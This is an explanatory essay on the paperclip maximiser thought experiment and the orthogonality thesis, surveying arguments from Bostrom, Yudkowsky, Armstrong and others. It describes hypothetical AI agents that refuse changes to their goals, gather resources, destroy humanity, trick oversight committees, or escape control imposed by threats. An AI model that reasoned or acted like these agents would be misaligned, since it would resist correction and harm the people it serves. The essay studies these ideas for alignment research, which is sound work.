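# The paperclip maximiser and the paperclip minimiser: can a highly intelligent agent have any final goal?

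## The paperclip maximiser, its origin and the thesis it illustrates

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined, highly capable artificial agent whose only aim is to increase the number of paperclips. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The paperclip minimiser is the same agent with the opposite aim, to have as few paperclips as possible. People mostly bring it up as an objection, arguing that if every goal has an equally possible opposite, the two agents cancel out and we can learn nothing from either. The strength of this objection depends on what one thinks the maximiser shows, and the people who use the example disagree about that and about who thought of it.

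The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser in a short paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest humans at almost everything, including scientific invention, social skills and general wisdom. He then listed the ways in which such an intellect would differ from earlier technologies, one of which is that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might, for example, have the service of humanity as its highest goal and feel no desire to revolt. He also thought it perfectly possible that its sole goal would be "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and that it would resist with all its might any attempt to alter that goal.

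Paperclips come up again near the end of the paper, where Bostrom discusses what could go wrong. The creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves. Or a well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing its goal system and end up with a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips. It would then turn all of the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom tells this story in a few sentences, without describing the programmers' mistake, in a paper he called a "cartoonish sketch" of some selected ideas.

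The machine destroys people because they are made of matter that it can turn into paperclips, not because it is hostile to them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected on his blog to calling such an entity a psychopath, since the word implies a deviation from human norms, which never applied to it. He thought one might as well call a nuclear weapon a psychopath.

Much of the writing on this subject appeared on the discussion site LessWrong. Its encyclopaedia entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, gives two reasons why paperclips suited the example: nobody is likely to build such a machine, and paperclips carry little apparent danger or emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. If the machine killed people in order to abolish cancer, readers would argue about whether the end was worth it. Paperclips avoid that argument, because readers cannot suppose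 that the machine has found something precious which humans are too narrow to appreciate. Other pointless goals would work as well. In a later paper Bostrom gave the examples of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and calculating the decimal places of pi for ever.

Because making paperclips is such a trivial goal, the agent sounds like an idiot. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who has used the example for more than twenty years, described two kinds of listener in a podcast conversation, MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). Some people respect intelligence and readily accept that a very intelligent machine would be powerful, but cannot see why it would bother with paperclips. Others think of computers as lifeless things that do what they are told, so they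 find it obvious that a machine might make paperclips for ever, but cannot see how it would become powerful. The orthogonality thesis addresses the first group's objection, but not the second group's doubt.

### The terms

The debate uses several ordinary words in narrow senses, and "intelligence" causes the most trouble. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used it to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His 2003 definition had also included general wisdom, so one could fairly ask whether anything wise would turn the galaxy into paperclips. The newer definition leaves out wisdom and morality. Bostrom chose it because skill at reaching goals matters most to someone trying to work out what a system would do. A critic may prefer a richer sense of the word, in which case the thesis is about something the critic would not call intelligence, but which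 could still plan better than people do.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach a final goal. For almost everyone, paperclips are instrumental, a means of keeping papers together. Keith Henson treated them that way on SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology. He suggested that a machine which thought about what paperclips are for might switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, reconsider sticking papers together at all and start making magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, replied by asking why any of that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. He wrote that "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated", meaning that such a mind would go on learning about metallurgy, weapons and gravity, and would improve its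 methods without changing its final goal.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent rarely knows for certain what its actions will lead to, so for each action it multiplies each possible outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. A maximiser of some quantity is an agent whose utility function rises with that quantity.

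Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry by Yudkowsky and others on a reference site about AI alignment, has the most exact version. There the agent's utility is linear in paperclips multiplied by the seconds for which each one lasts, counted over the whole life of the universe. If n paperclips ever exist, and the first lasts t₁ seconds, the second t₂ and so on, then, leaving aside the choice of unit,

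U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

One clip that lasts ten years counts for as much as ten clips that last a year each, so the agent has a reason to prevent rust. Because its utility is linear, the trillionth clip adds as much as the first, and the agent never has enough. It would also give up 999 certain clips for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million equally durable ones, because the expected value of the gamble is 1,000 clips.

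Other wordings describe slightly different agents. The goal of Bostrom's 2003 machine is to manufacture as many clips as possible. Read literally, this would let it melt its clips down and make them again, counting them each time. Under Arbital's formula, melting clips only loses clip-seconds. In 2012 Bostrom referred to the total number of paperclips in the agent's future light cone, the part of space and time that it could ever affect. These differences don't matter to the orthogonality thesis, but they matter more when the goal is reversed. The paperclip minimiser has the maximiser's utility function multiplied by minus one. Under Arbital's formula, this gives it a reason to destroy existing clips, whereas reversing "manufacture as many as possible" gives it no such reason.

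The core of Arbital's definition is that whenever the agent has evaluated the consequences of two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. The agent does not have to examine every possible action, which no real agent could do. Saying that it "wants" paperclips does not imply a feeling either. In the conversation with Harris that MIRI published, Yudkowsky reduced the agent to two factual questions, namely how many paperclips would result from a given policy, and which policy would lead to a very large number of them. A system that repeatedly works out which action leads to the most paperclips, and then takes that action, is a paperclip maximiser, whatever else happens inside it.

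### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in the 2012 paper. He asked the reader to imagine a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. The axes are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so one can move along either without moving along the other. The thesis states that an agent with "more or less any final goal" could "in principle" have more or less any level of intelligence.

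The words "more or less" cover some exceptions that he named. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold very complex motivations. To count as having a motivation at all, an agent may need to connect it properly with its decision-making machinery, which again takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently desires to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions exclude only small areas at the edges of the graph, and none of them rules out combining great intelligence with a simple goal such as making paperclips.

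The qualifier "in principle" is important to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom explained in a footnote that the thesis makes most combinations of goal and intelligence logically possible, but does not imply that it would be practically easy to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, even for somebody who already knew how to build the intelligence. So a goal of paperclips might be as hard to install reliably as a goal of kindness. In the body of the paper, though, he remarked that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with a humanlike set of values. The two statements are consistent, because a simple goal could be hard to install and humanlike values harder still. But the remark about ease is a claim about engineering that Bostrom asserted in passing, and the orthogonality thesis does not include it or depend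 on it.

Yudkowsky states the thesis more boldly. He told Harris that there can be an arbitrarily powerful intelligence that pursues arbitrary tractable goals, with no defect in its intelligence, no elaborate special case in its code and no very weird method of assembly. Weak orthogonality is the claim that some possible design, however contorted, yields an agent with the goal. Strong orthogonality is the claim that holding the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. Bostrom's footnote commits him only to something like the weak version, while Yudkowsky defends the strong one. An argument for the thesis can easily support the weak version without establishing the strong one.

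Neither version of the thesis implies that intelligence and values are unconnected in people. Yudkowsky told Harris that he had a small objection to the word "orthogonality" because making a human smarter may well change that person's values. He said that some agents' reported goals can shift as they become more intelligent, and that this is true of humans but not of a paperclip maximiser. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals an agent could have, and leaves open how a particular mind's goals would change as it became more intelligent.

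Yudkowsky had once missed this distinction himself. Late in 2004, in an SL4 message headed *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalled that he had believed in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He traced the mistake partly to his parents and other people he found annoying, who had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and still did in 2004, but defending the connection in humans had predisposed him to expect it in machines.

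### Three claims in one story

People usually use the paperclip story to argue for three claims at once: that such an agent is possible, that it would be dangerous, and that people are likely to build one. These claims need different kinds of support, and much of the disagreement over the story arises because one person attacks one claim while another defends a different one.

The orthogonality thesis is the general claim that a highly intelligent agent could have any final goal, and the paperclip maximiser is one instance of it. A single instance does not prove the thesis, since someone could grant that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is conceivable and still hold that a highly intelligent agent could not keep certain other goals, such as incoherent ones. People usually generalise from the instance, however, arguing that if intelligence can serve even a goal as empty as making paperclips,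 it is hard to say which property would disqualify a goal.

A paperclip maximiser is a threat only if it has great power and a reason to use it on things that people need. In an earlier version of LessWrong's entry, preserved in the revision history on the Alignment Forum, a maximiser with roughly human intelligence might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or begin to manufacture them. Bostrom assumed far more power in 2003, when he supposed that the first superintelligence might well be unrivalled, able to bring about almost any outcome and to thwart anyone who interfered. LessWrong's entry describes an intelligence explosion, in which the agent repeatedly improves its own abilities because better abilities mean more paperclips. It adds that a narrower ability might be enough in a society already run largely by machines. The reason to take resources comes from a separate thesis,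 instrumental convergence, according to which agents with very different final goals would adopt similar instrumental ones, such as gaining matter and energy. A person could therefore accept the orthogonality thesis in full and still expect the first paperclip maximiser to be switched off.

The economist Bryan Caplan raised the question of likelihood in an exchange with Yudkowsky. Responding on Econlib (2016) to one of the premises, that AIs are not automatically nice, he called it a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature, group or species is automatically nice, humanity included. He argued that the alarming conclusion requires the premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because he expected governments to build un-nice AIs on purpose, and this scared him no more than un-nice governments already did. He may be too relaxed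 about governments, but he is right that showing an outcome is possible does not show that it is probable.

Defenders of the example do not predict that an AI will literally make paperclips, as LessWrong's explanation of the choice makes clear. When they discuss likelihood, they generally use "paperclip maximizer" in a wider sense, which a closing note on Arbital explains. They mean that a failed AI will pursue some goal not very near to what humans want, with a result as worthless to humans as a universe of paperclips. This prediction is much harder to dismiss than the literal one, but it also needs much more support than a thought experiment can give, because it depends on how people actually build these systems.

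### Who thought of it, and what it was for

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky sent a message to the Extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology. He wrote that the hostile AIs that worried him would have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems extremely stupid to us only because we judge it with our full moral architecture. Bostrom's paper came out the same year.

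That suggests Yudkowsky had the idea first, but the dates don't prove it. A mailing-list post can appear within minutes, while a paper for a conference volume takes months to reach print, so Bostrom may have written his sentences before March. He was reading Yudkowsky, since his reference list includes two of Yudkowsky's works, one on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement and one on friendly AI. But he credited nobody for the paperclips. The volunteers who edit LessWrong's entry have changed the attribution at least twice, and the revisions on the Alignment Forum credit first Bostrom, then conversations between the two men around 2003, and finally Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. Although Yudkowsky's text has the earlier date, Bostrom's was the first version with a plot, and both could have come from a conversation that nobody recorded.

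The quarrel matters because the two men meant different things by the example. Most people take it as a story about a bad instruction, in which somebody tells a powerful machine to make paperclips, forgets to mention everything else that matters, and gets what they asked for. Venkat Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, still introduces it this way, as a thought experiment about poorly specified artificial intelligence in which someone gives a capable AI a single objective. Researchers call this an outer alignment failure, meaning that people gave the system the wrong goal.

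Yudkowsky says he intended a different scenario, in which the builders never ask for paperclips. They try to give the system some other goal, perhaps a perfectly good one, but the process that produces the system leaves it with one nobody chose. Researchers call this an inner alignment failure. It can happen because training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. Once the system is powerful enough to pursue its actual goal without restraint, it looks for whatever satisfies that goal with the fewest resources. In a tweet of December 2018, Yudkowsky described a utility function that looks random to us and whose "maximum utility per gram" happens to come from tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips. LessWrong's editors renamed the agent the "squiggle maximizer" in the site's entry so that readers wouldn't picture an office-supplies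 factory.

The early texts offer little support for the claim that this was the original lesson. The March 2003 sentence describes the agent's goal but not how the agent acquired it. In the 2004 SL4 message, Yudkowsky told Henson that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course", which sounds more like advice to someone choosing a goal than a warning about goals that nobody chooses. The remark was offhand, though, so it is weak evidence. LessWrong's editors seem to have had doubts too, since one revision of the entry stated the original lesson as fact and a later one reports it as something Yudkowsky has since said. Bostrom's text also fits the popular version less closely than people suppose. His programmers make a mistake "in designing its goal system", but he never writes that they asked for paperclips.

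The difference matters most when choosing a remedy. If the problem is a bad instruction, a more careful one is at least the right sort of remedy, however hard it may be to write. If training can produce a goal unrelated to the instruction, even a flawless instruction might change nothing, and the builders would need a way to find out what goal the system had acquired. Both readings rely equally on the orthogonality thesis, because if great intelligence ruled out such a goal, a machine could not destroy the world for the sake of paperclips, whether on request or by accident.

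## The case that a highly capable agent can have any final goal

The arguments for the orthogonality thesis vary a good deal in strength. The weaker ones mostly remove a reason to expect the thesis to be false, while the stronger ones describe how someone could build a mind with an arbitrary goal. Most of them appear in Arbital's entry *Orthogonality Thesis*, and the comments there include some good objections.

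### The size of the space of possible minds

Bostrom argued that people underestimate how different an AI could be from us when they picture it as a strange new kind of person. All human minds form a small cluster in a much larger space of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to us about as different as two people can be, but if you saw their brains side by side, you might not be able to tell which was whose. Even an alien would probably care about things like food, injury or offspring, because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

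Bostrom borrowed an illustration from Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently never asked why a giant insect would find a human woman attractive. They treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on the observer's mind. Someone who asks why a machine would bother with anything as dull as paperclips makes a similar mistake by assuming that the machine would find them dull, as humans do.

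Arbital argues from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are two to the power of a million possible minds. The claim that none of them wants paperclips has that many chances to be false, because a single exception would disprove it.

The problem is that the same argument could be made for any property, as the entry admits. Anton Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, compared it to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. There are infinitely many, but a theorem guarantees that none of them has two. For example, 60 is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 and no other product of primes. A large number of candidates doesn't help if something rules out every one of them. The argument therefore shows only that anyone who calls a brilliant paperclip maximiser impossible needs a reason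 that covers every possible mind, and the fact that no human would want to maximise paperclips doesn't do that.

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, looked for a hint in human minds, the small part of the range of possible minds that we know. He listed famous scientists and inventors by character, counting Darwin as very humanitarian and Newton as vindictive. His examples of real evil included Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons unit, and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who posted bombs to strangers. These are only a few anecdotes, but they count against the idea that great intelligence reliably makes people kind.

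### Facts and values

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality described how things are and then, without explanation, started saying how they ought to be. Nobody can conclude "I ought to go outside" from "it is sunny" without adding something like "it is better to be warm than cold". Hume also wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger.

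Arbital's argument requires only that we can settle many factual questions without first settling what is good, so it does not depend on whether an "ought" can ever follow from facts alone, which philosophers still dispute. Yudkowsky reduced the paperclip maximiser to two questions that can be settled this way: how many clips a policy would produce, and which policy would produce a great many. For example, whether a new steel mill would yield more clips than a new mine depends on ore, energy and transport, so someone who loved paperclips would get the same answer as someone who hated them.

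An agent that simply acts on its beliefs about what will lead to more paperclips need not be making any mistake. When it takes a person apart for raw material, it acts on the true belief that this will lead to more paperclips. It has no view about what the person's life is worth, because it never works that out. Its behaviour is therefore not evidence that paperclips matter as much as people, or that morality is a matter of taste. Someone can believe in objective moral truths and still accept that a machine could ignore them, unless they also believe that moral truths must motivate anyone who understands them.

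This argument leaves out that a good reasoner also has to decide what to think about. Human scientists do much of their work out of curiosity, so an agent that cared only about paperclips might neglect electromagnetism and fall behind. Arbital's reply is that the agent only has to see that electromagnetism will be useful for making paperclips later. If a critic can predict that neglecting it would lead to fewer paperclips, an agent that forecasts at least as well as the critic would predict this too, and would study it. This seems right for an agent that is already very capable. A weaker agent that can't tell in advance which research will be useful might do better with some built-in curiosity.

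Bostrom drew on a different part of Hume's work, his theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act because action also needs a desire. If that is true, an agent could learn everything there is to know without acquiring a new final goal. But Bostrom did not want the orthogonality thesis to depend on this theory. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also be built so differently from humans that nothing inside it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Bostrom did not show that any of these possibilities is actual. They mean that refuting Hume's theory would not by itself refute the thesis, but they do not prove the thesis.

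The Humean argument shows that reasoning well about facts does not require good values. It leaves open whether anybody could build a mind that separates facts from values so cleanly, and in people the two are often mixed.

### Being paid to make paperclips

Suppose trustworthy aliens offered us a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special intellectual difficulty in making a lot of them. We would open mines, build factories and pay for research into metallurgy. We would also keep eating, because starving workers can't make paperclips. According to Arbital, we would still plan sensibly if the aliens offered a galaxy's worth of resources per clip and paperclips became everyone's top priority.

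Clever people often pursue ends they don't care about when somebody pays them, so planning for paperclips is a problem that intelligence can solve. The planning seems the same whether the planner wants the clips for money or for their own sake, because it involves the same questions about ore and factories. If so, an agent that wants paperclips without being paid could plan for them as well as we could. This argument improves on the Humean one because it starts from an ability that we know exists.

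The payment argument also makes strong orthogonality, the claim that having a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it, more precise. For any rule that scores outcomes, an agent that wants a high score for its own sake can be at least as good at bringing about high-scoring outcomes as you would be if somebody paid you to do it.

Weak orthogonality requires only that some design exists, so it can be true even if strong orthogonality is false. Suppose a mind could be made to care about paperclips only by giving it a blind spot, so that it never noticed how pointless they are. Such an agent could still exist, so weak orthogonality would be true. But the blind spot would damage the agent's thinking in other ways, and a superintelligence that made paperclips for pay could outplan it, so strong orthogonality would be false.

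Some goals can't be achieved even by someone who is paid to pursue them. Arbital's example is to make the SHA-512 hash of the quantum state of the universe equal zero as often as possible. A hash function scrambles data into a number that nobody can steer towards a chosen value. Another such goal is to make the number of apples on a table even and odd at once. An agent with either goal would fail, but so would anyone the aliens hired to pursue it, so these goals are not exceptions to the thesis.

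A defender of the thesis could misuse that reply by calling a goal intractable whenever an agent with that goal turned out to be impossible. To prevent this, Arbital counts a goal as intractable only if it is hard to find actions in the outside world that achieve it. It would count against the thesis if an agent that wanted paperclips had unusual trouble making sure that it would go on wanting them, while an agent that wanted to be nice to all sentient life did not. Arbital's version of the thesis also doesn't cover goals that prescribe how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.

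The doubtful step is the one from paid to unpaid work. People who make paperclips for money have ordinary human motives, and the money connects those motives to the paperclips. Without it, something else has to keep the planning aimed at paperclips. Armstrong suggested using a threat. If someone holds a gun to your head, you will work hard at filing papers or walking dogs, although your only final goal is not to get shot. The gun has no effect on your intelligence. A single machine could contain both parties. One component measures progress towards a goal G, and punishes or erases the rest of the machine if progress is too slow. The rest is a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything else, so the whole machine, seen from outside, pursues G. The first component need not be clever, since it only has to measure progress.

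A cleverer captive would look for a way to take the gun. Armstrong applied the gunpoint argument only to human-level machines, and he added that a humanlike captive might soon adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to side with their captors. The payment argument and its gunpoint variant make weak orthogonality very plausible, but they give less support to the strong form, because every clever paperclip maker we can point to has some other reason for making paperclips.

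### Gandhi and the pill

One objection is that an agent that starts out wanting paperclips might choose a better goal once it is intelligent enough to rewrite itself. The standard reply uses the example of Gandhi, who does not want people to be murdered. Somebody offers him a pill that he knows will make him want to kill. He refuses it because he expects that taking it would lead him to murder people, which he thinks would be bad. He would be pleased with the murders after taking the pill, but this doesn't change his decision, because he makes it using the values he has now.

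The paperclip maximiser is in the same position if somebody offers to make it care about the welfare of sentient beings. Write U for its present utility function and V for the proposed one. It compares

E[U | keep U] with E[U | switch to V]

where E stands for the expected value. Both sides contain U. The agent takes V into account only as a cause of its future behaviour, and an agent that acts on V will make fewer paperclips. It therefore turns the offer down. An agent that would keep its final goal in this way even though it could rewrite itself is reflectively stable.

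Bostrom listed some exceptions, in which an agent may have reason to change its final goals. If others can inspect its goals, it may gain by adopting a final goal of keeping its promises, since they will then trust it enough to make deals. It may also change its goals to please or frustrate others who care what they are. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. Or it may delete part of its utility function if storing that part uses more resources than it is worth. A pure paperclip maximiser has no final goal about its own goals. The other three reasons could apply to it, but it would change its goals only if it expected the change to produce more paperclips. Humans seem much more relaxed about letting their values drift, and Bostrom suggested that this might often be because we do not know precisely what our final goals are.

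The Gandhi argument undermines the hope that a paperclip maximiser would give up paperclips as soon as it could. But an agent that wants to keep its goal could still lose it by making a mistake while rewriting itself, much as people lose languages they meant to keep up. In the comments on Arbital, Geraschenko added that an agent's efforts to preserve its preferences do not show that it can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. The argument also depends on there being a paperclip maximiser to begin with, which requires a design.

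### Designs that leave the goal open

A textbook rational agent has one part that predicts what each action would lead to and a separate utility function that scores the results. A designer could give the agent a different goal by swapping the function and leaving everything else alone. Armstrong remarked that the thesis would be trivially true for an AI built like this, but he also pointed out that many minds are not built this way. An observer may be able to summarise a person's choices with a utility function, but that does not mean there is one in the person's head to replace. The same is true of neural networks and of programs evolved by trial and error.

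AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the best-known design that can be given any goal. At each step it receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced its history of observations and rewards, and gives more weight to shorter programs. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power of −ℓ, so a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight. AIXI uses these weighted programs to predict the rewards that would follow from each possible course of action, and takes the first action of the course with the highest expected total. This procedure doesn't depend on what the rewards are for, so somebody could connect them to a paperclip counter or to a measure of human happiness. Armstrong called AIXI the best theoretically possible agent among those that maximise a reward signal,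 up to a finite constant.

One such agent is enough to refute the claim that every possible intelligence must end up valuing some particular thing. But nobody could ever run AIXI, because it would have to work through infinitely many programs, including some that never finish, and no general method can tell which those are. A variant called AIXI-tl limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, which makes it computable, but it would still need an impractical amount of computing power.

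A more important limit for paperclips is that AIXI maximises only its reward signal, or at most some function of what it senses. If its reward comes from a camera that counts paperclips, a good photograph of paperclips held in front of the lens would earn the same reward as real ones. Arbital concedes that it would not be easy to alter AIXI so that its goal was to create something in the world, such as massive diamonds. So the most famous proof that the goal is a free choice does not, strictly speaking, cover a paperclip maximiser. Arbital answers that the thesis requires only that at least one suitable design exists, not that every design can accept every goal.

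Armstrong imagined a second agent that partly avoids this difficulty. A vast computer outside the universe knows the laws of physics, works out the future, and advises an obedient agent inside, so it can make predictions about actual paperclips. But Armstrong still assumed that the goal was measurable, and he deliberately set aside the problem of how a machine's symbols come to refer to things in the world.

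The simplest of these formulas also describe agents that cannot rewrite themselves, so the result might not hold for agents that can reflect on themselves. Arbital responds by citing research on "tiling" agents, which build successors that share their goals. By early 2017, researchers had described agents that could reason about themselves and keep their preferences, with a computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they consider. If this means 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, a statement of size 5 takes about four billion steps, and for one of size 10 the number of steps has more than 300 digits. All the published designs left the choice of utility function open.

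A critic who accepts these designs has to argue that people could make them efficient for kind goals but never for paperclips, which would be a strange coincidence. But a real mind consists largely of shortcuts, and nobody has shown that the same shortcuts suit every goal equally well, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in the comments. The constructive argument comes close to proving weak orthogonality for agents with unlimited computing power, but defenders need a further argument for agents that could fit inside the universe.

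### Armstrong's restricted thesis

Armstrong argued for the orthogonality thesis, but he began by conceding that it is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he made an exception for agents that want to be stupid, though he added that it is hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent in the first place. He made another for agents that want to impress people who want them to be less efficient. A third exception comes from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it cannot prove a certain statement about itself. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself, and this goal is mathematically incompatible with changes in its intelligence.

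Armstrong also excluded goals that are too complex to use. An agent cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale if writing down its goal takes five planets' worth of material, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks its goal. With these exclusions, his thesis is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". He did allow impossible goals, such as disproving modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P then Q". An agent with this goal would soon work out that it amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

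Some later statements of the thesis include his exclusion of unwieldy goals. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, for example, says that intelligence can in principle serve "any compact goal".

To get from impossible agents to possible ones, Armstrong imagined a being like AIXI, with unlimited resources and some goal G. Its task is to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G there. If it succeeds, its design is an example of the agent we were looking for. It doesn't matter that the designer itself could never exist, since we only want to know whether there is a design for it to find. But if no efficient design for G exists, the designer will fail, however intelligent it is. The thought experiment therefore doesn't settle the question. Its use is to show how much a critic has to believe. Someone who denies the thesis, Armstrong argued, must hold that for some goal G:

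- no efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world;
- a being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one;
- a highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI;
- a highly motivated society, human or alien, could not achieve G by its own efforts;
- no pattern of rewards could train a highly efficient intelligence to follow G, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one.

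The other items on the list follow from the first and show how strong it is. Armstrong thought the claim about a human society ran counter to everything we know about human nature. That item repeats the payment argument with a civilisation in place of a person. The list is very persuasive when G is making paperclips. But a critic of the literal thesis needs only one goal for which all of this holds, and may pick the strangest one available, so the critic is committed to less than the list suggests. Armstrong's "more or less" allows a few exceptions, so his version of the thesis can still hold if some very strange goals are ruled out, but not if whole families of ordinary ones are.

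He then argued that if people could build a human-level AI, they could probably give it any goal that some human has had, from those of religious saints to those of serial killers. Designers could push such goals further with rewards, combine them, or change them at random and then repair any damage to the agent's intelligence. They could even build what he called an anti-agent, whose only goal is to thwart another agent.

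He distinguished two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligent AI. "Incompleteness" would mean that no superintelligence we design could have goals from certain large categories. "Convergence", a much stronger claim, would mean that all of them would end up with one of a small set of goals. He argued against convergence on the grounds that builders would try to prevent it. Builders who have a goal G will want their AI to have it too, and they will take precautions if they suspect that intelligence tends to replace G with something else. Convergence requires every such precaution to fail, for nearly every G. He also questioned why people who expect designers to fail to give an AI the intended goal should expect all those failures to lead to similar goals, since accidents and bugs would more naturally produce varied ones.

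*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Armstrong defined convergence as a needlessly strong claim and argued only against that claim in the rest of his paper. This is a little unfair, since he did remark that his argument also counts against incompleteness, "but in a weaker fashion". The weakness is real, however, because refuting the idea that all superintelligences would share a few goals does not show that every ordinary goal is possible for them.

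Armstrong did not claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build, and defended only the more modest claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on their final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a similar claim, that training a very capable AI system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This weaker claim is enough to support Armstrong's main practical conclusion, that designers cannot count on an AI being moral just because it is intelligent. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further, claiming that current methods can in practice produce an enormous variety of final goals. None of the arguments above would establish that.

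### The Oracle

Armstrong's best argument about superintelligence uses an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers human questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain decision. Suppose we connected an Oracle to a human-level AI whose goal is G. The human-level AI thinks of some possible actions, asks the Oracle what each would lead to, and takes the one that best serves G. If G is making paperclips, the AI might ask how many there would be in a century if it bought a steel mill, and how many if it paid for research into asteroid mining. The combined system is a superintelligent AI with goal G. Anyone who thinks no such AI can exist must therefore deny that anyone could ever build an Oracle.

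That is hard to deny, because every superintelligence must be able to do much of what an Oracle does. It has to predict the results of its actions to choose among them. The critic has to claim that only agents with certain goals can have this general skill, and that they would lose it if their goals changed.

In Armstrong's description, though, the human-level AI has to think of the plans itself, and it might ask the Oracle about a million of them without hitting on the one a superintelligence would have found. It could instead ask the Oracle which plan would lead to the most paperclips, which is also a factual question. The Oracle would then be doing nearly all the planning, and a critic who expects every superintelligence to become moral would say that it would refuse to answer, or lie, once it saw what the answers were for. This critic accepts Armstrong's conclusion that Oracles are impossible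 but does not find it absurd. Even if Armstrong's argument succeeds, it supports weak orthogonality better than strong, because a machine in which one part has to question the other may well be slower than an integrated one.

Armstrong had other constructions of this sort. In one, a committee of human-level AIs devoted to G checks everything that a superintelligence does. He conceded that this would fail if the superintelligence were so far beyond them that it could always trick or seduce the committee. In another, a variant of the payment argument, a benevolent AI agrees to pursue G for one day in return for something very good afterwards. Its owners switch it off that night without giving it the reward, and the next morning they start a fresh copy and make the same offer. The AI's behaviour during the day is just an algorithm's response to its inputs, so a critic would have to say that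 an algorithm can behave like this only if it will go on running afterwards. Armstrong admitted that such tricks might not work in every case, but he thought that a critic had to rule out every trick that anyone could think of.

### Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also prove something absurd. Arbital tests its own case for this flaw by checking whether the arguments would also show that there are brilliant minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5.

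The argument from the size of mind-space leaves open whether an agent that wants paperclips can be highly capable. If there are so many possible minds that some must want paperclips, then some must also be wrong about arithmetic. We would expect minds that are wrong about arithmetic to be weak or defective in other ways, and a critic can expect the same of minds that want paperclips. Arbital concludes that, for anyone who doesn't already accept the orthogonality thesis, this argument supports at best an "ultraweak" version of it.

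One form of the Humean argument rests on the fact that something inside a mind causes it to judge that curing cancer is better than making paperclips, and that a mind with different internal causes would judge differently. This argument fails because the same is true of the judgement that 2 + 2 = 4. It is stronger if it includes a difference between facts and values. A mind needs accurate beliefs about quarks to predict what they will do, but there is no "better than" relation among quarks for it to get wrong. Designers can therefore change what a mind prefers without making its predictions worse, but they cannot do this with its arithmetic. An agent that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will put two paperclips in a box, add two more and expect to find five, and it will make similar mistakes in its engineering and accounts, whatever its goal is.

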